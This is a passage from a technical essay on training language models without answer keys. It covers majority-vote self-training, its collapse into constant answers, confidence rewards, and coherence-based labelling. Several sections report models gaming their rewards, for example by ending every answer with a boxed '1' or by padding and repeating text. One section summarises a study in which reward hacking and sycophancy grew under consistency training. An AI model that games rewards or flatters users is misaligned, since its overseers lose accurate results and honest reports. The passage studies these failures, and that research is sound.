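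The replies make it reasonable to use coherence as a rough guide to a system that nobody has trained to be coherent, but they are much less reassuring about training. "Most cases" describes cases that nobody selected, while training selects for high scores, including those that are high for the wrong reasons. Perhaps the most relevant result is in Scheines and Wheeler's *Coherence and Confirmation through Causation*, which shows that the causal structure linking the evidence and a hypothesis is sometimes enough to determine whether coherent evidence supports the hypothesis more, less or no differently. Training changes this structure. After training, samples agree partly because earlier agreement was rewarded, and not just because the model's reasoning tends to lead to the same answer.

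The arithmetic of independence is certain, but working out how dependent a particular model's samples become during training requires an account of the training itself.

### The trained model sets its own target

In majority-vote training, the model supplies both the answers and the standard that judges them. He and colleagues worked out where this leads, starting from a common training objective:

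$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r$ is the majority-vote reward, 1 or 0, for a response $y$ to question $x$. The second term is an *anchor*, a penalty that keeps the trained model $\pi$ close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs. The best compromise between reward and penalty has a known form:

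$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The weight of every response with the majority answer grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and the weight of every other response stays the same. If the majority answer had a share $p$ of the probability, its new share $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.72. If an answer starts with a 40% share, one update raises its odds from 0.67 to 1.81, a share of 64%. Two more updates raise the share to 83% and then 93%. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

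These gains repeat because He and colleagues' derivation replaces the reference model with the current one at every round, so the penalty never includes the distance already covered. If the reference stayed at the original model, the best share would remain 64% however long training continued. But even with a fixed reference, the penalty has to be strong to make much difference. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, which would take the same answer from 40% to over 99.99% in one full update.

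Real training takes only one gradient step per round, so it moves only part of the way to each round's optimum. He et al. state in Theorem 1 that the majority share still approaches 100%, and that the remaining gap eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. If every step reached the optimum, that factor would be $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 at $\beta=1$.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer to a question never changes and that every step makes progress. He et al. first defined progress as a rise in the majority share, which isn't quite enough. A share that goes from 40% to 45% to 47.5%, gaining half as much each time, keeps rising but never passes 50%. Their proof uses a stronger version, in which every step covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum.

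The result is pure *sharpening*. In the limit, the model gives only responses that lead to its original majority answer, in the same relative proportions as before. It loses the lines of reasoning that led to other answers and learns no new ones. He et al. sketch a similar argument, though not a full proof, for rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text.

In a test of the theorem, a model was trained on four maths problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answers never changed. On one problem, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 99.8% at the fiftieth, and the other three ended between 98.5% and 99.4%. So the theorem describes training well when its assumptions hold, but training on a single problem with 1,024 samples is close to the best case for those assumptions.

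### A ceiling, and how accuracy falls through it

For example, a model might be trained on a hundred questions that satisfy the theorem's assumptions. On 60 questions, the majority answer is right and makes up 60% of the model's answers. On the other 40, the majority answer is wrong, and the right answer makes up 20%. The model's accuracy starts at 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%. As the majority answer's share on each question approaches 100%, accuracy approaches 60%, the proportion of questions whose initial majority answer was right.

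This explains how a model can improve a good deal without an answer key and then stop improving. A majority vote among enough of the untrained model's samples would have reached the same 60% ceiling. Training makes the vote unnecessary, but the model still can't solve any question that voting would have missed. On the 40 questions where the majority was wrong, its chance of a right answer has fallen from one in five to zero. If the majority is wrong on many questions, a model could end up less accurate than it began.

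If the majority answers stayed fixed during training, the model's final accuracy could not be lower than the share of questions whose first majority was right. In practice, it often is. In runs with seven models, He and colleagues found that the majority-vote reward eventually matched the correct reward less than 1% of the time, so majorities that had been right must have changed.

Small samples are one reason a model's most common answer can change during training. Practical training often uses far fewer than 1,024 samples, and He and colleagues typically use eight. Suppose a model gives the right answer 55% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time. With eight samples, the wrong answer wins outright in 26% of rounds and ties in another 26%. With 1,024 samples, it wins in fewer than one round in a thousand. On a close question, a chance run of wrong majorities early in training can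 therefore put the wrong answer ahead, though on average the rewards still favour the leading answer.

The more important reason is that one set of parameters is used for every question, while the theorem assumes a separate model for each. Consider an example with invented numbers. The most common answer to each of ten questions is "0". On an eleventh question, the right answer has a 50% share, "0" has 30% and other answers have 20%. A full update at $\beta=1$ on the eleventh question multiplies the weight of its right answer by 2.72. But suppose each update on the other ten questions also multiplies the weight of "0" on the eleventh by 1.22. Together, those ten updates multiply it by about 7.3. The weights on the eleventh question are then 1.36 for the right answer, 2.19 for "0" and 0.2 for the rest. The right answer now has a 36% share and "0" has 58%, so from the next round on, training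 rewards "0" on this question too.

In one experiment, He and colleagues sampled answers to 1,024 questions once, took the majority answers as fixed targets, and made 1,024 updates. The model came to agree completely with those targets, but its accuracy fell to zero on three sets of competition problems outside the training data. Nothing in the training had constrained its answers to other questions. That many updates on old samples might damage a model under other rewards too, so the result is better evidence for spillover to other questions in general than for a problem specific to majority votes.

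As this account would suggest, collapse depends on the number of training problems. In runs of equal length, training on 32 problems never led to collapse, while training on 512 always did. He and colleagues suggest that a model can overfit a few problems without changing its behaviour in general. Spillover isn't always harmful. When they trained a model on single problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right.

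### A constant answer is easier to learn

Spillover also gives a constant answer an advantage over correct ones. Updates towards "0" on different questions reinforce each other. Correct answers vary, so an update towards 25 on one problem and an update towards 7 on another don't add up to a push for any particular answer. A better method of solving problems would also carry over between questions, but it requires coordinated changes in how the model handles many different texts, while giving the same answer everywhere requires little more than raising the probability of one token in general.

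This reasoning is plausible, but there is less direct evidence for it than for sharpening. The clearest case is the model that learned to answer "0" to unrelated science problems. He et al. saw other shortcuts with rewards based on confidence. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, because token probabilities multiply. At 90% per token, ten tokens have a joint probability of 35% and a hundred have 0.003%. Rewarding the model's average certainty over all tokens led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. But these rewards directly favor brevity or repetition, so they don't show that training picks the easier of two solutions with equal scores. Majority voting does give equal scores to a model that understands and one that always gives the same answer, and it got worse more gradually in the same comparison.

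Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, tested an even simpler reward that only penalised length. A nearly empty response scores best under this reward, yet training Qwen3-8B on it raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 67.9% to 88.7%, slightly above the 88.4% of a model trained with correct answers. Zhang and colleagues used no anchor, and every label-free reward they tried eventually led to collapse, so they stopped each successful run at its peak on a validation set, which they needed an answer key to find.

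Part of the gain may come from more responses finishing within the length limit that Zhang and colleagues set, since a model that exceeds the limit is cut off before it answers. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower than the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which would make sense if its responses were often cut off. Whatever the cause of the gain, training on a reward can improve a model before it reaches an empty optimum. Another of their rewards added up the model's certainty over every token, which favored longer responses, and both Qwen models trained on it got worse from the start.

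The starting model also made a large difference. Llama-3.1-8B declined immediately under every label-free reward. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has the same basic architecture but was also trained on reasoning data from a stronger model. It improved modestly under some of the rewards before it collapsed. From the start, the weaker model could reach the empty solutions but probably couldn't solve the problems.

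## What happens when a model is trained to agree with itself?

In theory, majority-vote training should help while the model's answers to each question converge on the majority answer, and do harm once updates on some questions start changing its answers to others. Several groups have now trained models long enough to observe both effects.

### From solving problems to answering "1"

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths, on three sets of problems: 12,000 from a collection called MATH, 919 from past papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and 17,398 mostly harder problems from a collection called DAPO. For comparison, they also trained the model on the true answers. They tested every version on competition problems outside the training sets.

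At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on each set. On MATH and AIME, it did about as well as training on the true answers. On DAPO, the two methods gave similar accuracy at first, but the majority-vote run peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached. At 16 problems per step, the model had trained on at most 9,600 of the 17,398 problems by then, so its accuracy began to fall before it had gone through the whole set once.

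Accuracy then collapsed, at the same point that the reward jumped and the model's outputs moved sharply away from the original model's. By step 1,200 the model answered every problem with some incoherent text and a boxed "1". For example, one problem asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5. The right answer is 8, but the model's whole response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

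A model can earn the full reward by ending every sample in "1", because all 32 samples then match the most common answer. A model that solved every problem could earn no more. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the text before it can be anything. Reasoning may even lower the reward, since a model that works through a problem will sometimes make a mistake and reach a different answer from its other samples.

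The reward also can't move the model out of this state. If every sample gets a reward of 1, the average is also 1, so every advantage is 0 and the reward produces no gradient. Only the anchor could then move the model back toward the original, and Shafayat and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001. At that weight, a divergence of 100 from the original model reduces a response's reward by only a tenth.

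A larger model with different pretraining, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, but it stayed stable on MATH and had mixed results on AIME. The stability on MATH may be partly due to the length of the runs, because the 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed on MATH when trained for more than two passes through the problems. These 14-billion-parameter runs are the largest of the majority-vote experiments described here, so it is uncertain how well the pattern applies to the much larger models that companies deploy.

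### Ways to stop in time

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used the true answers to track the model's accuracy during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so stopping there preserved most of the gain. This method still needs a small answer key, because the majority-vote reward keeps rising as accuracy falls and so can't show when to stop.

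Another remedy is to take the majority answers from the original model once and never update them, so that training can't change its own target. This made training much more stable and gave about the same accuracy as updating the majority answers during training, which suggests that the updates had added little. But in He and colleagues' experiment with fixed targets, accuracy on other problems still fell to zero.

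The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues selected these problems in two ways, by how often the original model was right and by how often its samples agreed, which requires no answer key. With either selection, the model completed three passes without collapsing and did about as well as a model trained on the true answers to all of DAPO. Three passes take about 1,090 steps, long enough for a model trained on the full set to collapse. But the reward soon reached about 0.9, which left little to learn from, and they warn that longer training could still end in collapse.

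*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids long runs by training in a few separate rounds. For each problem, the model produces eight answers. If at least half agree, the method pairs a response giving the most common answer with one giving the least common answer, and trains the model to prefer the first. Pairs with a wider vote margin count for more. The improved model then produces new pairs for the next round, which requires a larger majority. Prasad and colleagues also had a model write extra problems, and used the same voting rule to discard those without a clear answer.

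They tested this on Llama-3 8B, using the school problems of GSM8K and the harder ones of MATH. The table shows how often the model's single most likely answer was right:

| | Untrained | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Two rounds with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.2% | 61.0% | 63.9% | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| MATH | 14.5% | 17.4% | 19.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% |

After two rounds, the model scored less than one percentage point below a model trained on true answers, and the third round added almost nothing. The accuracy of an eight-way vote stopped improving earlier. On GSM8K, it was 71.5% after one round, 71.1% after two and 70.8% after three.

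The voting threshold also involved a trade-off. On MATH, raising it from 10% to 50% of the votes improved the pairs and increased the trained model's accuracy from 15.4% to 17.4%. At 70% the pairs were better still, but fewer than 700 remained, and accuracy fell to 14.8%, barely above the untrained model. Prasad and colleagues used a set of labelled problems to find the best threshold and to choose which checkpoint to keep. So, as with early stopping, they used an answer key to decide how to train, though not in the training itself. For the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, they had no such set and reused the training length that had worked on MATH. Accuracy still rose from 11.6% to 18.1%, slightly above the 17.2% of Llama-3 70B, a model almost nine times as large.

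### Are the early gains real?

Many of these experiments use Qwen models, which makes the gains harder to interpret. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites work in which Qwen models improved even when the reward had nothing to do with correctness, and models may also have seen old competition problems during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues therefore included AIME 2026, which was released after all their models. Training Qwen3-8B only to be brief raised its AIME 2026 score from 9.2% to 36.7%, while training it on true answers raised the score to 36.2%. Memorised solutions can't explain the gain from brevity training, though finishing more responses within the length limit might explain part of it.

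The results of Prasad and colleagues are also hard to dismiss. They come from a different family of models, and on GSM8K the trained model's single answers were right 63.9% of the time, while an eight-way vote by the untrained model was right less than 59% of the time. If training only made each question's existing majority answer more likely, the trained model shouldn't have beaten the vote by that much. Some of the difference may come from learning to present answers properly, but some could also come from improvement on one problem carrying over to others.

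*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* provides evidence for this carry-over. It compared the updates that majority votes and true answers would produce from the same samples, in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After correcting for the random choice of problems, it found that the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error.

Many of the votes were wrong, including the majority vote on 76 of the 256 problems in the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base. The combined update from that batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76 problems, even though their own labels favoured wrong ones. This is because a problem's own label has little effect on the model's answer to it. At practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in that answer comes from the problem itself, and the rest comes from the other problems in the batch.

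This works only if the wrong labels are wrong in different ways. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* tested this by reversing some of the true rewards and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative value means they point away from each other. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share by taking reward from the longest right responses and giving it to the shortest wrong ones cut the cosine to 0.29, and reversing about 30% this way cut it to −0.13. So a few errors that all favour the same kind of response can do more damage than many unrelated ones.

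A short training run supports the idea that training on some problems helps a model solve others. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in the MATH-500 test set. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Training on true answers raised the accuracy of a 64-way vote on the whole test set from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority-vote training raised it only to 77.2%. The errors of successive updates also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. These runs stopped long before Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed, so they explain the early gains better than they explain how long the gains last.

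### Five rewards and how each one fails

Majority voting is one way to reward a model for settling on an answer. A study by He and colleagues compared it with four rewards based on the model's confidence, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with settings tuned separately for each. In the formulas below, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\pi_t$ is the model's set of probabilities for that position. $H$ is entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out, and $U$ gives every possible token the same probability.

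| Reward | Formula | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,\pi_t)$ | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ | Repetition |
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | Very short responses |

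The last two rewards use the same token probabilities but fail in opposite ways, because one averages the log-probabilities over the response and the other multiplies the probabilities. Suppose a model writes a solution of 100 tokens and gives each a probability of 90%. The average log-probability is −0.105. If the model then repeats itself for another 400 tokens, each with a probability of 99.9%, the average rises to −0.022, much closer to the maximum of 0, although the solution is no better. The same repetition reduces the product of the probabilities by about a third.

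The token-level entropy reward is also an average, so easily predicted padding raises it. Majority voting ignores the text before the final answer, so neither padding nor brevity directly raises the reward. A model can still exploit majority voting by changing its final answers, as the Qwen2.5 model did, but the decline was slower in this comparison.

The formulas alone don't show why self-certainty worked for longer than the entropy rewards. He et al. suggest that comparing the model with a uniform distribution puts gentler pressure on it than directly raising the probability of its output. But self-certainty is also an average over tokens, and repeated text should score well on it, so averaging can't be the whole reason the entropy rewards led to repetition.

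He and colleagues then tried to prevent collapse by varying the randomness of sampling, the number of samples, the batch size and the strength of the anchor. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and a run that combined the most stable choices still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. They conclude that collapse may be a basic limit of such rewards rather than an engineering problem. One small model and four kinds of setting aren't enough to establish that, but larger models have failed too, so it is reasonable to expect collapse in a long run on a large, difficult set of problems.

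### Why a few problems are safer than many

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems separately, going over each one 100 times with the trajectory-level entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model's most likely answer was right both before and after training, or wrong both times, and the model mostly became more confident in it. Two of the other three went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the sample with the highest reward had usually been correct even before the change, so the model had already rated good solutions highly when they weren't yet its most likely answer.

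These are the same two problems that the model learned to answer correctly after training on mostly wrong answers to other problems. That test was easy because the model was already close to answering both correctly, so a general increase in confidence may have been enough.

He and colleagues trained a model on sets of up to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each time. Training on 32 or 128 problems never led to collapse, while training on 512 or more always did. The model trained on 32 problems also diverged about half as much from the original as the one trained on 512.

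He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which over 40% of the original model's samples agreed on a wrong answer. After 100 steps, none of the votes during training were right, but accuracy on two other sets of competition problems had improved. This is hard to reconcile with a warning in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training repeatedly on the same problems lets errors accumulate. Perhaps errors do accumulate, but mostly in the answers to those problems.

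A model can lose accuracy even on the small set of problems it trains on. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct adapted to the 30 problems of AIME 2025, which were far too hard for it. Almost all the majority answers were wrong from the start. Agreement rose towards 100% and accuracy fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues' stronger model also settled on a single answer to nearly every one of the 30 problems of AIME 2024, but it stayed accurate.

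Why should the number of problems matter so much? Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on a simple model, in which each of $N$ problems has two possible answers. Let $z_i$ be the strength of the model's preference on problem $i$, positive for one answer and negative for the other. Part of this preference is specific to the problem, and part comes from a parameter that all the problems share. With $\eta$ for the step size and $\lambda$ for the influence of the shared parameter, each update changes the preference on average by

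$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle.$$

Here $F(z_i)$ is the push towards the answer that is currently ahead, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term makes the model more certain of its separate answer to each problem. It weakens as $N$ grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term moves the model towards giving the same answer to every problem. It doesn't weaken as $N$ grows, because the shared parameter receives the pushes from all the problems.

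If the model leans toward one answer on half the problems and the other answer on the rest, their effects cancel and the second term is zero. Random sampling soon creates a slight imbalance. With three samples per problem, this imbalance grows while the model gives its preferred answers less than about 79% of the probability, and shrinks once it gives them more. The outcome is therefore a race between the model's growing certainty and the growing imbalance. With few problems, the model becomes certain of its answer to each before the imbalance matters, but with many, the imbalance has time to grow until every problem gets the same answer. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) also describes majority-vote training as a race, but between the leading answers to a question.

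In Ding's simulations, the threshold for collapse ranged from 60 to 8,740 problems, depending on the strength of the shared parameter. Halving $\lambda$ raised the threshold by a factor of four or slightly more. So the theory explains why there should be a threshold, but not why Qwen3-1.7B-Base has one between 128 and 512 problems.

Ding also tested the explanation on a small neural network that reads six digits and decides whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. An ordinary version often collapsed, and did so more often when trained on more problems. A version designed to cancel any push towards the same answer on every input never collapsed until Ding added a shared push back in. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse in such networks. Measurements taken before training correctly predicted whether a run would collapse in only 71% of cases,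 and one network that appeared to be at no risk collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

A bonus for using both answers equally often stopped Ding's network from giving every question the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network became confident and gave a balanced mix of answers, based on some salient pattern in its internal features that had nothing to do with the sums. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that a fixed bonus for rare answers prevented collapse if the program added it before a standard step that divides rewards by their spread, but not if it added the bonus afterwards.

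### What consistency does to other faults

A model can also be consistent in ways that have little to do with getting maths answers right or wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave each of 108 models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, one of four faults. They then trained the models on their own outputs using methods meant to increase consistency, and measured whether the fault grew or shrank.

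The first fault was reward hacking, such as writing a program that contains the answers to its tests instead of solving the task. The second was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The third was reliance on misleading cues, such as the word "ambiance" in restaurant reviews. The last was sycophancy, which models learned from training only on users whose arithmetic was correct, so that they agreed with users even when the arithmetic was wrong.

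Five of the seven methods had the model produce new training examples. They kept the most confident of three answers, the best of several differently sampled answers, answers that agreed across formats, answers the model had revised, or answers it had scored. The other two, BCT and ACT, trained the model to react the same way to a plain question and to one with a misleading cue. BCT matched the model's words, and ACT matched its activations.

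| Fault | Runs in which the fault shrank | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Misleading cues | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Africa and Mani first considered whether the methods had picked the wrong answers. A method that keeps the highest-scoring of several answers will strengthen a fault if that fault is more common among high-scoring answers. But in most cases the fault was about equally common among high-scoring and low-scoring answers. In a test on reward hacking, using a single answer worked at least as well as choosing from several.

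Africa and Mani concluded that the main cause was a shift in the training examples as a whole. The answers a model writes under these procedures differ in style and content from its usual output, and training on them changes its behaviour even without any selection among them. To check this, they trained each model on its single most likely answer to each question. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy barely changed. Choosing the most confident answer raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its answers raised it by 7.8. They therefore attribute the growth in sycophancy to selection and scoring, but that doesn't quite fit the larger increase, because the revision method doesn't choose between answers.

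They also suggest why the faults respond differently. Reward hacking takes many forms that depend on the details of a task, so pressure to be consistent may disrupt it. Agreeing with the user works almost everywhere, and the sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise. In support, they found that the answers of an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much on the reward-hacking prompts as on the sycophancy prompts. This is only indirect evidence, since a difference between two models doesn't show how stable either one's behaviour is.

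The starting model also mattered. Sycophancy grew by 19.8 points on average in Llama models that had only been pretrained, but hardly changed in versions already trained to follow instructions. In the few runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking grew, reversing one of the main results. Africa and Mani did only one run per setting at that size, so it is too early to say that scale was the cause.

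Other researchers have used consistency training to reduce sycophancy. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports that training a model to behave the same on clean and altered prompts made it less sycophantic and less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict between their results and similar earlier work to how the models behaved before training. They argue that if a model answers plain questions honestly, training it to give the same answers under pressure makes it honest there too. Their own models were often sycophantic even on plain questions, so the training made them repeat those sycophantic answers elsewhere.

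The training also had a side effect that Africa and Mani had not built into the models. On a standard test of harmful requests, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. Other kinds of further training can also weaken a model's refusals, so training for consistency may not be the cause.

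## Does searching for the most coherent set of answers find the true ones?

Majority-vote training judges one question at a time, so a model can score well with unrelated answers. A coherence score covers a list of questions and depends on how well the answers fit together. The best-known method for maximising such a score is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues built around mutual predictability. ICM searches for a coherent set of labels without changing the model, then trains the model on those labels as if they were correct.

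### How the search works

On its own, mutual predictability favours giving everything the same mark. Suppose a model is shown 99 of 100 correct marks on maths solutions and gives the hidden one a probability of 90%, whichever one is hidden. The correct list then scores 100 × log₂ 0.9, or −15.2. If all the marks are "true" instead, the model is shown 99 "true" marks and might give the hidden one a probability of 99%, for a score of −1.5. The constant list scores higher even if half its marks are wrong.

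ICM therefore also counts the contradictions in the list, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, and subtracts them, with $\alpha$ setting the balance:

$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

The rules behind this count are simple. One rule for comparisons is that if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements. One is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another is the reverse. The other two compare cheating on a program's tests with writing correct code, again in both directions. Of the 16 ways to mark the statements true or false, four are logically consistent. Two of those four follow a single idea, with one favouring honesty and correct code and the other favouring lying and cheating. They are mirror images, so no rule of logic can separate them. The pretrained model assigns the first a higher probability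 because it has learned roughly what "harmless" means. The loss in Contrast-Consistent Search provides no such help, since Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy it.

Nobody can try every way to label thousands of examples, so ICM builds its set of labels gradually. It starts by giving about eight examples random labels. At each step, it picks an example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labeled examples. If this creates a contradiction, the program tries each consistent way to label the two conflicting examples and keeps the best. Wen and colleagues added this repair because the penalty alone left many contradictions.

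The new list replaces the old one if it scores higher. A lower-scoring list may also be accepted, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a list that scores 5 lower has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 4% chance at the 256th. Accepting some lower-scoring lists early helps the search recover from a bad start. On one dataset, accuracy fell only moderately even when all the initial marks were wrong.

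### Close to the answer key, except on poems

The results were so good that Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake. They removed the true labels from their data files and ran the method again, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. The table gives accuracy on test examples:

| Task | ICM | Comparison labels | Contrast-Consistent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) | 67.0% |
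| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) | not tested |

On the blog posts, where people had managed only 60%, ICM drew out an ability that human labels would have missed.

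Wen and colleagues also made labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had errors in random places. Models learned less from these than from ICM's labels. ICM's errors presumably follow the model's own understanding of the task, which makes the labels easier to learn from but also makes the model unlikely to detect the errors.

The logical rules mattered much more on some tasks than others. Without them, the search almost always gave every Alpaca comparison the same label, but this seldom happened on TruthfulQA.

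Wen and colleagues designed one test for ICM to fail. They made pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. A coherent set of labels for the poems does exist, but it follows some other standard, and the score can't be used to detect this.

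They also tried a faster version of ICM on a commercial model. It labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train a reward model, a program that scores responses during further training. The resulting Claude 4 Sonnet assistant on average matched one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The original announcement by Wen and colleagues had reported that an assistant based on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. With Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average than ICM's. It reached 66% on two difficult test sets, where most of the other reward models scored close to chance. Good human labels can therefore still teach a strong model something that searching its existing ideas doesn't find.

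### Which part does the work?

Mutual predictability may matter less than it seems. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested the components of ICM separately. Putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels can't teach a model which answers are right, so much of the gap must come from the model not recognising the task or the expected form of the answer.

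A simple alternative called bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of the gap. The model labels some examples, then labels more with those earlier labels in its prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues also corrected contradictions in each round. Bootstrapping never calculates mutual predictability, but it may raise it indirectly because each new label depends on earlier ones. A researcher who supervised this work wrote, in a comment on Wen and colleagues' announcement, that the work had made them more sceptical that mutual predictability is important.

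Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA experiment leaked information about the true labels. Its logical rule required two answers to the same question to have the same mark if their true labels matched and opposite marks otherwise, so the program had to read the answer key to apply it. For example, the dataset asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong, so the rule forces all three to have the same mark, and a model that recognises one as wrong also marks the other two correctly. The leak probably explains only part of the result, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately without the rule.

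Shrivastava and colleagues got poor results when they tried to reproduce the search itself, using the published code and settings that the original team confirmed. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65%, then fell to 60%. They declined to report the peaks because someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop the search. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

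With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on true labels gained around 10 percentage points. The simpler label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that small training sets mainly draw out what a model already knows, while larger ones can teach it something new.

### Coherence measured in bits

If these methods use no labels, where does the information about correct answers come from? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, answer that it comes from the pretrained model. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ as

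$$\chi=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P(a_i\mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})=\log_2 P(a_1,\dots,a_n).$$

The coherence score $\chi$ adds up the log-probability of each answer given the answers before it, which gives the log-probability of the whole set. Under an ideal code, $-\chi$ is also the number of bits needed to describe the set, so this kind of coherence score is a compression score of the same answers with the sign reversed. The identity is exact for true probabilities but approximate for language models, because their predictions depend somewhat on the order of the examples.

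Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with sauces. They ask what people put on burgers and what they dip fries in, and assume these shares:

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fries: mayonnaise** | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| **Fries: ketchup** | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| **Fries: other** | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Mayonnaise for both foods has a coherence of log₂ 0.3, or −1.74. The other four combinations have −2.51 each, so mayonnaise for both is the most coherent. But mayonnaise isn't the most popular choice for either food. On burgers, for example, 30% of people use it and 35% use mustard.

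Suppose we have to guess the habits of a random person from the table. Guessing mayonnaise twice gives a 30% chance of getting both answers right, compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. But guessing mustard and ketchup gets more answers right on average, 0.7 compared with 0.6. The most coherent set has the best chance of being entirely right, though another set can have more right answers on average. Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the share of right answers, so even a perfect search with perfect probabilities may not maximise it.

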